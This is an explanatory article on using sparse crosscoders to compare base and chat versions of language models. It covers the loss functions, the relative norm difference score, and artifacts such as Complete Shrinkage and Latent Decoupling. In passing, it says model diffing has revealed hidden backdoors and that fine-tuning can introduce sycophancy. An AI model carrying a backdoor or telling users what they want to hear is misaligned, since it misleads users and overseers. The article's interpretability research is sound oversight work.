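# Using crosscoders to find features that exist only in chat-tuned language models

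## What a crosscoder is and how it compares two models

A crosscoder is a small neural network trained on the internal states of two language models at once. Training produces a dictionary of recurring patterns in those states and a measure of how strongly each pattern appears in each model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), a note they asked readers to treat as preliminary.

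The two models are usually a base model, trained only to predict text, and a chat model, which is the same model after further training to follow instructions and converse as an assistant. Google publishes both versions of its small model Gemma 2 2B, so outside researchers can train crosscoders on the pair. Some entries in the resulting dictionary appear to belong only to the chat model. If they do, they are a partial list of what chat training added to the model.

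### Why compare two models at all

Programmers usually review a new version of a program by reading a "diff", a list of the lines that changed since the last version. Model diffing applies the same idea to neural networks. It compares a fine-tuned model with the model it came from to study what fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) changed inside it. In presenting a 2026 model-diffing project, Anthropic says such comparisons have already helped researchers understand chat models, reveal hidden backdoors and find undesirable behaviour that nobody had trained for.

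Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, so it should leave fewer changes to understand than there are parts in the whole model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and adds that fine-tuning often introduces faults such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A follow-up post by the same team, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, qualifies the second claim. Base models can probably show such faults too, and fine-tuning likely changes how often they occur and what triggers them.

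Researchers were comparing neural networks long before anyone spoke of diffs. Lindsey and colleagues trace one line of work back to a philosophical paper by Laakso and Cottrell, who described each network by the distances it puts between data points and compared those distances. In 2017, SVCCA introduced a similarity measure that is unaffected by any linear transformation of the activations. Methods like these compare whole representations and often produce a single number, which reveals little about what the differences are. Other researchers looked for individual neurons that behave alike in separate networks.

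As far as Lindsey and colleagues know, the idea of diffing models for safety review originated with OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Chris Olah, a member of that team and later a co-author of the crosscoder note, pitched it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. Roger Grosse had the same idea independently in unpublished work. Crosscoders provided a practical tool for model diffing, and by September 2026 *SharedSAE* (2026) described them as "the standard instrument of model diffing".

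### Activations, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has one vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called an activation. The activation reflects both the token and the text before it. In Gemma 2 2B, each activation has 2,304 numbers. A crosscoder for model diffing typically uses activations from one layer near the middle of both models. Minder and colleagues chose layer 13 because they expected it to have the richest representations.

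The individual numbers mean little to a human reader. Most interpretability research assumes that a model stores a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and that the further the activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model plausibly needs many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model fits in more concepts by letting their directions overlap. This works if each concept is rare, because then only a few are present at any one token and the overlaps seldom cause confusion.

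A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo this packing. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a latent, or in many papers a "feature", and consists of a rule for when and how strongly it fires, and a direction that it adds to the sum. Researchers assign a meaning to a latent afterwards by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly, but the method doesn't guarantee that those texts will have anything in common.

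Training adjusts the dictionary to make a loss as small as possible. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write the usual loss of an SAE in a form equivalent to this one, averaged over the training text:

$$L_{\text{SAE}} = \|\mathbf{h} - \tilde{\mathbf{h}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \, \|\mathbf{d}_j\|$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the true activation and $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ is the reconstruction. The non-negative number $f_j$ is the firing strength of latent $j$, and $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the direction it adds. Double bars denote the length of a vector. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes firing so that the network uses few latents per token. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The penalty includes the length $\|\mathbf{d}_j\|$ because otherwise the network could make every firing strength tiny and every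 direction correspondingly long, which would give the same reconstruction with almost no penalty.

### One set of firing strengths, two reconstructions

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both models. Training a separate SAE for each model would instead give two dictionaries with no agreed way of matching their entries.

Comparing two models with a crosscoder begins with running the same text through both and pairing their activations at the same point in the text. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), which extended the method to models of different families, used 100 million of these pairs, from an equal mix of web pages and logged chatbot conversations.

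A chat model is trained on conversations in which special tokens, known as template tokens, mark the start and end of each user and assistant turn. The base model has not been trained on this format. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, found that the official Gemma template often broke the base model, so they labelled the turns with the plain words "User" and "Assistant" instead. Using the template for the chat model alone would have given the two models different text. They also noted that some latents peculiar to chat may fire mostly on the special tokens, and a crosscoder trained without those tokens cannot learn such latents.

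The encoder then turns each pair of activations into one list of firing strengths. For latent $j$ it computes

$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x) + \mathbf{e}_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\right)$$

where $x$ is the text up to and including the current token, and $\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x)$ are the two models' activations at that token. The learned vectors $\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{chat}}$ pick out what latent $j$ responds to in each model. Each dot multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The learned constant $b_j$ sets how much evidence the latent needs before it fires, and ReLU replaces any negative result by zero. Evidence from both models thus goes into the same total, and the latent has one firing strength, whichever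 model the evidence came from.

Two decoders rebuild the two activations from that one list:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{m}(x) = \mathbf{b}^{m} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{m}, \qquad m \in \{\text{base}, \text{chat}\}$$

The formula applies once to each model, with $m$ standing for "base" or "chat". Each latent has a direction for the base model, $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}$, and another for the chat model, $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$. The lengths of these two directions are the latent's decoder norms. The offset vectors $\mathbf{b}^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}}$ are the same for every token.

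Under this design, a direction in one model and a direction in the other count as one latent if they activate together, on the same tokens and in the same proportion. They may differ in length and even point different ways. An older approach by Yun and colleagues, which followed concepts from layer to layer within a single model, required a concept to keep the same direction throughout. A crosscoder has no such requirement, so it can compare models whose internal spaces do not line up.

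The original version of the method, the L1 crosscoder, minimises this loss, again averaged over the training text:

$$L = \|\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}} - \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}} - \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

The squared terms are the reconstruction errors in the two models. The last term penalizes each latent by its activation strength times the sum of its two decoder norms, and $\lambda$ again sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty has the same form across papers, but Lindsey and colleagues write the loss without $\lambda$, and Minder and colleagues halve the two error terms and leave them unsquared.

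A toy example has two latents and activations of only two numbers. Latent A has the direction (0, 1) in both models. Latent B has the direction (2.0, 0) in the chat model and (0.3, 0) in the base model. On one token, latent A fires at 2 and latent B at 1.5, and the offsets are zero.

- The chat reconstruction is 2 × (0, 1) + 1.5 × (2.0, 0) = (3.0, 2.0).
- The base reconstruction is 2 × (0, 1) + 1.5 × (0.3, 0) = (0.45, 2.0).

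If the true activations are (3.1, 2.0) in the chat model and (0.5, 2.1) in the base model, the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.0125. The penalty before weighting is 2 × (1 + 1) for A plus 1.5 × (2.0 + 0.3) for B, or 7.45. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the total loss is about 0.097, mostly from the penalty.

Adding the two norms was a deliberate choice. Mathematically, a crosscoder is an SAE that works on the two activations joined into one long vector, and the natural penalty for such an SAE would use the length of the two directions taken together. Lindsey and colleagues report that this joint length gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of latents in use, but they recommend it only where finding latents that belong to one layer or one model does not matter. This is because, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain, summing the norms separately encourages latents with a substantial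 direction in only one of the models, while the joint length does not produce them. The sum therefore biases the crosscoder towards the model-specific latents that researchers use it to find. It also makes some shared concepts look exclusive to the chat model. This problem led Minder and colleagues to an alternative, the BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only the strongest firings in each batch of text and does not penalise the norms.

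### The relative norm difference

If a concept plays no part in the base model's activations, a base-model decoder vector for its latent would only add error, so training should shrink that vector towards zero. Lindsey and colleagues therefore proposed comparing the norms of each latent's two decoder vectors. A single norm is hard to interpret because the network can double how strongly a latent fires and halve both decoder vectors without changing either reconstruction. The ratio of the two norms stays the same under that change.

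Minder and colleagues write the comparison as a score between 0 and 1, the relative norm difference:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

The fraction is the chat norm minus the base norm, divided by the larger of the two. Latent B of the toy case has norms of 2.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, so the fraction is 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85 and the score is (1 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.925. Latent A has equal norms, so its fraction is 0 and its score is 0.5. The score is 1 when the base norm is zero and 0 when the chat norm is zero.

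Three ranges of the score have names:

| Class | Relative norm difference | What it means for the norms |
|---|---|---|
| base-only | 0 to 0.1 | the chat norm is at most a fifth of the base norm |
| shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | the smaller norm is at least four fifths of the larger |
| chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | the base norm is at most a fifth of the chat norm |

Latents that fall between these ranges belong to no class.

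"Chat-only" is thus a looser label than it sounds, because it allows a base norm of up to a fifth of the chat norm. Latent B, at 0.925, counts as chat-only, yet it supplies 0.45 of the 0.5 in the first coordinate of the base activation. A latent's direction in the base model can be much shorter than its counterpart in the chat model and still supply most of the base activation along that direction, if that activation is small.

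The score also depends on the size of the activations. In the Gemma pair, the chat model's activations are larger than the base model's, which Minder and colleagues observe shifts the whole distribution of scores towards the chat end. Jiralerspong and Bricken rescale the activations before training so that both models contribute equally. The score does not depend on where the two directions point, so a latent in the shared class can have quite different directions in the two models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret such a latent as one concept that the models use differently.

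Cut-offs are not comparable across papers. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count a latent as exclusive to one model only if its score is above 0.95 or below 0.05. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses a different score, the base norm divided by the sum of the two norms, so values near 1 indicate the base model. Latent B would score 0.3 / 2.3, or about 0.13.

### Three things "only in the chat model" can mean

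The claim that a concept exists only in the chat model can mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

"Chat-only" is used here in its weakest sense, meaning only that the latent's base decoder norm is near zero. This is a property of the particular dictionary that training produced, and anyone can check it by computing the score.

A stronger claim is that the base model's activations do not contain the latent. Minder and colleagues built a test for this called Latent Scaling. It takes the tokens on which the latent fires and checks whether some multiple of the latent's chat direction helps explain the base model's activations there. Chat-only latents that pass are called "chat-specific". A latent with a base norm of zero can still fail, because the penalty may have removed a useful base direction, or because other latents may be reconstructing the same content in the base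 model. A pass applies only to the layer and texts tested.

The strongest claim is that chat training created the concept, and neither the norms nor the activations on those tokens can establish that. Suppose a base model has a direction for someone turning down a request, which is active when the text describes a bank clerk refusing a loan. After chat training, the same direction also becomes active when a user asks how to build a weapon. On the user's question, only the chat model's activation contains the direction. A latent that fires only on questions of that sort would have a base norm near zero and would pass a test on the base activations, even though chat training had only applied an existing concept in a new context.

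The crosscoder cannot distinguish this case from a feature that is really new, because each latent has one firing strength for both models. If the base model uses the same direction on other texts, another latent has to represent that use, and the architecture does not link the two. Minder and colleagues list this among the significant limitations of their work and leave it as an open problem.

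## The first counts: Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma 2 2B

In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues used a crosscoder to compare Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. Kissane and colleagues soon repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and published the trained crosscoder. Both studies sorted latents by decoder norm alone. The idea of a chat-only latent started with the resulting counts, though later work overturned much of what the sorting seemed to show.

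### One million latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues had some reason to expect few differences. They cite earlier results in which fine-tuned models used much the same mechanisms as their base models, and others in which fine-tuning masked abilities that researchers could easily restore. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model also largely kept working on its fine-tuned version. If fine-tuning changes a few things and leaves most of the model as it was, a good comparison should classify nearly every latent as shared and only a few as specific to either model.

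Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder had one million latents and used activations from the middle layer of each model. As in every experiment in the note, the penalty added the two decoder norms. They wanted to know whether training the crosscoder would separate the latents that both models use from those that only one uses. They planned to interpret a latent found only in the fine-tuned model as something Claude had learned during fine-tuning, and a latent found only in the base model as something it had forgotten.

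The scores fell into three groups, which Lindsey and colleagues call obvious: one for the base model, one for the fine-tuned model and one shared by both. A latent can have any ratio of norms, so the scores could also have spread smoothly across the scale. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents of its own, or 0.4 to 0.5% of the dictionary.

The small total of exclusive latents fits the expectation. It is harder to explain why the two models have nearly equal numbers of them, since there is no evident reason why fine-tuning would remove as many concepts as it adds. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found near-identical numbers in later comparisons too.

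Lindsey and colleagues highlighted notable latents from both the base model and the chat model. Those from the base model represent exchanges between a human and an assistant that are at odds with the kind Claude is trained to have. One of them fires on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. One possible explanation is that representing how a phone assistant talks helps a model predict arbitrary text, but is less useful once the model is trained to be Claude. The decoder norms are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

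Lindsey and colleagues say that these examples are cherry-picked and that most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable. They often found clearly interpretable latents when they instead chose tokens of interest and inspected the latents that fired on them. They call the overall picture mixed. For the counts, the finding about the exclusive latents matters more because it concerns the whole group, while starting from interesting tokens favours latents that fire in places a reader already understands. The four or five thousand exclusive latents therefore can't all be treated as known differences between the models.

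### Shared latents that point in different directions

For almost all the shared latents, the directions in the two models were closely aligned. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that each of these latents represents the same concept and has the same function in both models.

But for a few thousand shared latents, the correlation between the two directions was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues did not study these latents in depth. They suspect the fine-tuned model is using a concept from the base model in a new way.

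Each exclusive group also contains roughly a few thousand latents. If the suspicion is right, a list of exclusive latents misses a comparable amount of change, because the norm score doesn't measure direction.

### The replication on Gemma 2 2B

Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, so nobody outside the company could check the Claude result. Other researchers can check the Gemma replication, and its code, *crosscoder model diff replication*, contains the details of the set-up.

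The dictionary had 16,384 latents, about a sixtieth of the number in the Claude experiment. The crosscoder used the activations entering layer 14, counting from zero as the code does. These are the output of layer 13, probably the same point that Minder and colleagues later chose. Training ran on 400 million tokens. Half came from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of one million logged conversations between people and chatbots.

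Before training, the code rescales each model's activations separately so that their average length is the square root of 2,304, or 48. It also drops the first token of every sequence, because activations there tend to be abnormally large. Each latent starts with two random directions of the same length, one per model, so its relative norm difference is exactly 0.5. The two directions are also nearly at right angles, as random directions in 2,304 dimensions almost always are. Any exclusive group, and any agreement between the directions of a shared latent, must therefore result from training.

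On average, 81 latents fired per token, and the reconstructions captured about 78% of the variance in each model's activations. When Kissane and colleagues ran the models with the reconstructions in place of the true activations, the models kept about 95% of their ability to predict text, where replacing the activations with zeros counts as losing all of it. They judged this good enough for research, with substantial room for improvement. Because the reconstructions miss more than a fifth of the variance, a concept can be missing from the base reconstruction but present in the base model.

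The three groups appeared again. Kissane and colleagues counted roughly 225 latents specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model. Minder and colleagues later counted the latents in the same crosscoder using their own score and cut-offs, and got slightly higher numbers, which are in the table next to those for Claude.

| | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 1 million | 16,384 |
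| Chat model only | 4,000 to 5,000 (0.4–0.5%) | 265 (1.6%) |
| Base model only | 4,000 to 5,000 (0.4–0.5%) | 98 (0.6%) |
| Shared | nearly all the rest | 14,652 (89%) |

The remaining 1,369 Gemma latents, about 8%, fall between the classes.

Part of the gap between the two Gemma tallies may come from the scoring. The analysis script in *crosscoder model diff replication* divides the chat norm by the sum of both norms, so a latent with a chat norm of 2.0 and a base norm of 0.3 scores 0.87. The same latent scores 0.925 on the scale of Minder and colleagues, whose chat-only cut-off of 0.9 corresponds to about 0.83 in the script. The script counts a latent as shared if it scores between 0.3 and 0.7, which means the smaller norm can be as little as 43% of the larger, while Minder and colleagues require at least 80%. The chat-only group is distinct enough that its count differs only modestly between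 the tallies, but the base-only count rises by more than half.

Unlike the Claude result, the Gemma result is lopsided, with nearly three chat-only latents for every base-only one. Kissane and colleagues did not know why, but thought it might be a peculiarity of Gemma 2 2B or caused by their training set-up. The chat model's larger activations are an unlikely cause, because the replication had already evened out the difference.

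### The latents Kissane and colleagues describe

Kissane and colleagues looked at only a handful of latents and, like Lindsey and colleagues, say that they cherry-picked the most interesting ones. They describe one from each group:

- Latent 2325, from the chat-only group, seems to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant starts to answer.
- Latent 12698, from the base-only group, seems to fire when the assistant starts to answer an instruction.
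- Latent 15, from the shared group, seems to fire at the end of acronyms in parentheses, and in both models it makes a closing parenthesis more likely as the next token.

They found that the shared latents were often easier to interpret than the others, but less interesting. The base-only latents were often hard to understand at a glance.

Latent 12698 reminded them of the smartphone-assistant latent in the Claude experiment. They suggested that fine-tuning may need to replace outdated representations of how users and assistants interact with new ones. A reader of their post replied that fine-tuning might instead leave the concept switched on all the time. Its contribution to the chat model's activations would then be the same at every token, and the crosscoder could absorb it into the constant offset of the chat reconstruction. The latent's chat norm would shrink to zero even though the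 concept had become more present in the chat model. Either process could produce a base-only score, so the score alone doesn't show which one occurred.

The pairing of 2325 and 12698 raises a similar doubt. Both fire around the moment when the user finishes and the assistant begins. The two models may represent that moment differently, or they may represent it in much the same way and the crosscoder has split one concept into a latent for each model. The norms would look the same in either case.

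Kissane and colleagues also repeated the check on directions, using the script's wider shared range. As in Claude, the vast majority of shared latents had closely aligned directions, with some notable exceptions whose alignment was low or negative. A few of the low values could come from latents that stopped firing early in training. Such a latent also stops changing, so it may keep roughly equal norms and two unrelated directions from its random start. The script does not filter out these latents, so they would count as shared, with an alignment near zero. They could not account for clearly negative values.

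### What the prompt format may have hidden

Kissane and colleagues replaced Gemma's template with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, which made the comparison fairer and probably lowered the chat-only count.

The most direct loss is of latents tied to the template tokens, which were missing from the crosscoder's training data. Minder and colleagues found evidence that this loss matters. The chat-only latents they could interpret in their own BatchTopK crosscoder suggested that these tokens play an important role.

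The plain labels may also have made the two models more alike on the tokens that remained. Transcripts with a speaker's name and a colon are common in ordinary text, so a base model can follow them reasonably well. The chat model learned its role as an assistant inside the template, and without the template it may partly revert to continuing a transcript. Both effects would reduce the difference the crosscoder had to represent. Kissane and colleagues did not measure either effect, and a direct test would need a second crosscoder that was trained with the template but otherwise identical.

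In the closest available comparison, Minder and colleagues trained their own L1 crosscoder on the same two models and counted 3,176 chat-only latents, twelve times the 265 in the replication. The comparison is loose because they used a larger dictionary and let about 100 latents fire per token instead of 81, so the format accounts for only some unknown share of the increase. But since the count changed this much with the same models, 265 is not the number of concepts that chat training added to Gemma 2 2B.

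### What a count by norms can show

The two experiments agree even though Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma 2 2B come from different companies and the dictionaries differ sixtyfold in size. This agreement might seem to show that chat training leaves a model with many concepts it shares with the base model and a small, separate set of new ones.

Both experiments used the same sparsity penalty. If that penalty sorts latents into three groups, a second experiment using it should also find three groups, regardless of the models. The replication shows that the result is not peculiar to Anthropic's models or code, but it cannot distinguish an effect of chat training from an effect of the penalty.

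Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder within a single model, in an experiment they present for a different purpose. It compared the activations just before an MLP layer (a block that processes each token's vector on its own) with the output of that layer. The relative norms again formed three clear groups, although no fine-tuning was involved, so this pattern can evidently arise without chat training. They interpret the latents found only after the layer as features that the layer had newly computed, which may well be correct.

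The exclusive groups disappear when the penalty uses the joint length of the two directions instead of the sum of their lengths. Minder and colleagues conclude that the clean division into three groups is an artifact of the loss function, not a meaningful distinction between kinds of concept. They also re-tested the crosscoder from the Gemma replication and found problems similar to those in their own L1 crosscoder.

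The 2024 counts show that training gave a small fraction of latents in the two dictionaries a direction of almost no length in one of the models, and that there were enough of these latents to form a separate group. This is a finding about the dictionaries and doesn't establish anything about the models themselves.

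## Why the sparsity penalty makes shared features look chat-only

The loss of the L1 crosscoder can push a latent's base norm to zero even when the base model represents the concept. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this can happen, both of which follow from the loss by short calculations. In Complete Shrinkage, the base model represents the concept more weakly than the chat model does, and the penalty shrinks the latent's small base norm to zero. In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder uses separate latents for the same concept in the two models, so each latent looks exclusive to its model.

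### Complete Shrinkage

Suppose a concept lies along the same direction in both models, with strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. One latent represents it and fires at strength 1 whenever the concept is present. Fixing the firing strength at 1 is harmless, since the norms can make up for it. Training then only has to choose two lengths, the chat norm $c$ and the base norm $b$. With a penalty weight of 0.8, large enough to make the effect easy to see, the loss is

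$$L = (1.0 - c)^2 + (0.3 - b)^2 + 0.8\,(c + b)$$

The two norms appear in separate terms, so each has its own best value. For the chat norm, the loss is lowest where $-2(1.0 - c) + 0.8 = 0$, which gives 0.6. The same equation for the base norm gives −0.1. A length cannot be negative, so the base norm stops at zero. In general, a concept of strength $s$ gets a norm of

$$\max\left(0,\; s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

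The penalty therefore takes up to 0.4 off each norm, whatever the strength of the concept. This reduces the base model's norm to zero, so the relative norm difference is 1.0, the highest possible score, even though the base model represents the concept at almost a third of its chat strength. The true strengths would give 0.85, which is outside the chat-only class.

A longer base direction would reduce the reconstruction error, but by less than it would increase the penalty. Extending it from zero to 0.1 would cut the squared error in the base model by 0.05, from 0.09 to 0.04, but would add 0.08 to the penalty.

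The next table repeats the calculation for other strengths in the base model. The chat strength is always 1.0 and the chat norm always 0.6.

| Strength in the base model | Base norm after training | Score after training | Score from the true strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

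Even a concept that is half as strong in the base model as in the chat model is labelled chat-only. Concepts that are equally strong in both models keep their correct score, and the scores of those in between shift towards the chat-only end.

This matters less when the penalty is small compared with the concept's strengths. If the strengths were 10 and 3 instead of 1.0 and 0.3, the same penalty would leave norms of 9.6 and 2.6 and a score of 0.86, close to the true 0.85. Complete Shrinkage is therefore mainly a risk for concepts that add little to the base model's activations. If the errors are unsquared, as Minder and colleagues write them, the threshold for Complete Shrinkage also depends on how much error the rest of the dictionary leaves.

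The same can happen when the base model represents the concept on only some tokens. Suppose it represents the concept at full strength on 30% of the tokens where the latent fires and not at all on the rest. The latent has only one base direction for both groups of tokens, so without a penalty the best length for that direction would be the average, 0.3. The penalty again reduces this length to zero.

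Ordinary SAEs have a related fault, known as shrinkage or feature suppression. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* attributes it to a conflict between the sparsity and reconstruction terms, which lets the network lower its loss by producing reconstructions that are too short. In an SAE, a latent's direction can end up too short, or the latent can go unused. A crosscoder latent can lose its direction for the base model completely and keep its direction for the chat model, which makes a shared concept look chat-only. The lost part of the concept ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

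### Why the penalty adds the two norms

With a penalty on the joint length of the two directions instead, the example has the loss

$$L = (1.0 - c)^2 + (0.3 - b)^2 + 0.8\,\sqrt{c^2 + b^2}$$

This penalty shortens both norms by the same factor, to about 0.62 and 0.19. Their ratio is still 1.0 to 0.3, so the score is 0.85, the correct value.

The two penalties differ in how much they increase when a feature gains a short base direction. If the chat norm is 0.6, extending the base norm from zero to 0.1 raises the sum from 0.6 to 0.7, but raises the joint length only to about 0.608. Because the joint length barely increases at first, a short base direction survives if it improves the reconstruction at all. The sum increases by the full base norm, however short the direction is. Minder and colleagues plot the slopes of the two penalties and find that the sum drives one of the norms to zero much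 more quickly.

The sum of the lengths favours latents that belong to one model. It also let Lindsey and colleagues compare the crosscoder's loss with that of separately trained SAEs, because each model's share of the penalty equals the penalty for an SAE with the same directions. The joint length penalises a shared latent less than two separate SAEs would. For example, two directions of length 1 have a joint length of 1.41, while two separate SAEs would count them as 2.

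Because the sparsity penalty adds the decoder norms for the two models, a base norm of zero doesn't show that the concept is absent from the base model. Minder and colleagues conclude that the L1 loss has no built-in tendency to learn better model-only latents.

Switching to the joint length may not solve the problem. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that it produces no exclusive latents. According to the calculation, it should still produce some, because a concept with a base strength of exactly zero gets a base norm of zero under either penalty. Concepts wholly absent from the base activations may be rare, or trained latents may mix them with content that both models share.

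### Latent Decoupling

Complete Shrinkage requires the concept to be weaker in the base model, at least on average, whereas Latent Decoupling can occur even if both models represent the concept equally strongly.

Suppose both models represent a concept with strength 2 along the same direction of length 1. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent that has an activation of 2 and a norm of 1 in each model. The penalty, before weighting, is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4.

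It can also use a pair of latents that both fire at 2 on the same tokens. One has a norm of 1 in the base model and zero in the chat model, and the other has the reverse. Each model's reconstruction receives the same vector as before, and the penalty is 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1) = 4. The same holds for any firing strength $\alpha$ and any pair of directions:

$$\alpha\left(\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\|\right) = \alpha\left(\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\| + 0\right) + \alpha\left(0 + \|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

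The shared latent gives the same errors and the same penalty as a pair of chat-only and base-only latents that represent the same concept, so the loss doesn't favor the shared latent. This tie is another consequence of adding the norms. If the penalty used the joint length instead, it would be 2 × 1.41, or about 2.8, for the shared latent and still 4 for the pair.

A tie alone doesn't explain why training would end up with the pair. In this simple case, the pair is even at a disadvantage because it takes up two places in the dictionary, while the shared latent takes up one. That disadvantage disappears when the two models represent the concept on partly different texts, the fuller case Minder and colleagues describe.

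In a simple example, at least one model represents the concept on each of 100 tokens, always at strength 2. Both models represent it on 60 tokens, only the chat model on 30, and only the base model on 10. The best dictionary for a human reader would have three latents: a shared one for the 60 tokens, a chat-only one for the 30, and a base-only one for the 10. But two latents can produce the same reconstructions if a chat-only latent fires on all 90 tokens where the chat model represents the concept and a base-only latent fires on all 70 where the base model does.

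| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for the shared latent | 60 × 2 × 2 = 240 | none |
| Penalty for the chat-only latent | 30 × 2 = 60 | 90 × 2 = 180 |
| Penalty for the base-only latent | 10 × 2 = 20 | 70 × 2 = 140 |
| Total penalty | 320 | 320 |
| Total number of firings | 100 | 160 |

The loss is the same again, but the misleading solution now uses one fewer latent. Its chat-only latent has a base norm of zero and a score of 1.0, even though the base model represents the same concept on 60 of the 90 tokens where the latent fires.

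The two-latent solution is also easier for the encoder to compute, because each latent depends on only one model's activations. In the three-latent solution, the shared latent has to fire when both models represent the concept and stay at zero when only one does, however strongly. A weighted sum followed by ReLU cannot do this exactly if the strength varies freely from token to token. The difficulty arises because each latent has a single firing strength for both models. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* lists a variant called the tied crosscoder, in which a latent's firing strength can differ between the models, so one latent could in principle cover all 100 tokens.

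After Latent Decoupling, other latents still reconstruct the concept for the base model, whereas after Complete Shrinkage the concept is left in the base model's reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues use this difference to tell the two artifacts apart. They found both in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, along with pairs of nearly identical chat-only and base-only latents.

### How BatchTopK chooses the latents that fire

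To address this, Minder and colleagues limited the number of firings directly. They adapted BatchTopK, which Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda had introduced for ordinary SAEs in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). An older technique, TopK, keeps the $k$ strongest latents on every token, whereas BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ per token across a batch of text, so the number can vary between tokens.

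For a batch of $n$ tokens, a training step of the crosscoder goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes a firing strength for every latent on every token, with the same formula as in the L1 crosscoder.
2. Each firing gets a ranking score, which is its strength times the sum of the latent's two decoder norms:

$$v(x_i, j) = f_j(x_i)\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

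3. The algorithm keeps the $n \times k$ firings with the highest scores in the batch and sets all the others to zero.
4. The decoders rebuild both activations from the remaining firings, and training adjusts the network to reduce the reconstruction errors.

The ranking score is the same quantity that the L1 crosscoder penalizes, but here it only determines which activations to keep, and the loss does not penalize it.

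In the toy crosscoder from the start, latent A has norms of 1 and 1, and latent B has norms of 2.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. On one token, A fires at 2 and B at 1.5, for scores of 4.0 and 3.45. On another, A fires at 0.5 and B at 1, for scores of 1.0 and 2.3. If $k$ is 1 and these two tokens make up the batch, BatchTopK keeps the two highest scores, 4.0 and 3.45, which are both on the first token. TopK would keep the highest score on each token, 4.0 and 2.3. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that BatchTopK lets the network use more latents on some inputs than on others. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda's SAEs reconstructed better with BatchTopK than with TopK at every value of $k$ they compared.

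Minder and colleagues' main experiment used a dictionary of 73,728 latents and a $k$ of 100. In a batch of 1,000 tokens, the algorithm would therefore keep 100,000 of almost 74 million possible firings.

A latent that is never selected gets no training signal from the reconstruction and can remain unused permanently. To prevent this, Minder and colleagues add a small extra term to the loss, which trains unused latents to reconstruct the error left by the others. For the larger model Llama 3.1 8B, they also lowered $k$ from 1,000 to 200 over the first 5,000 steps to keep latents from going unused, and they found that starting with shorter encoder and decoder vectors was crucial for training to converge.

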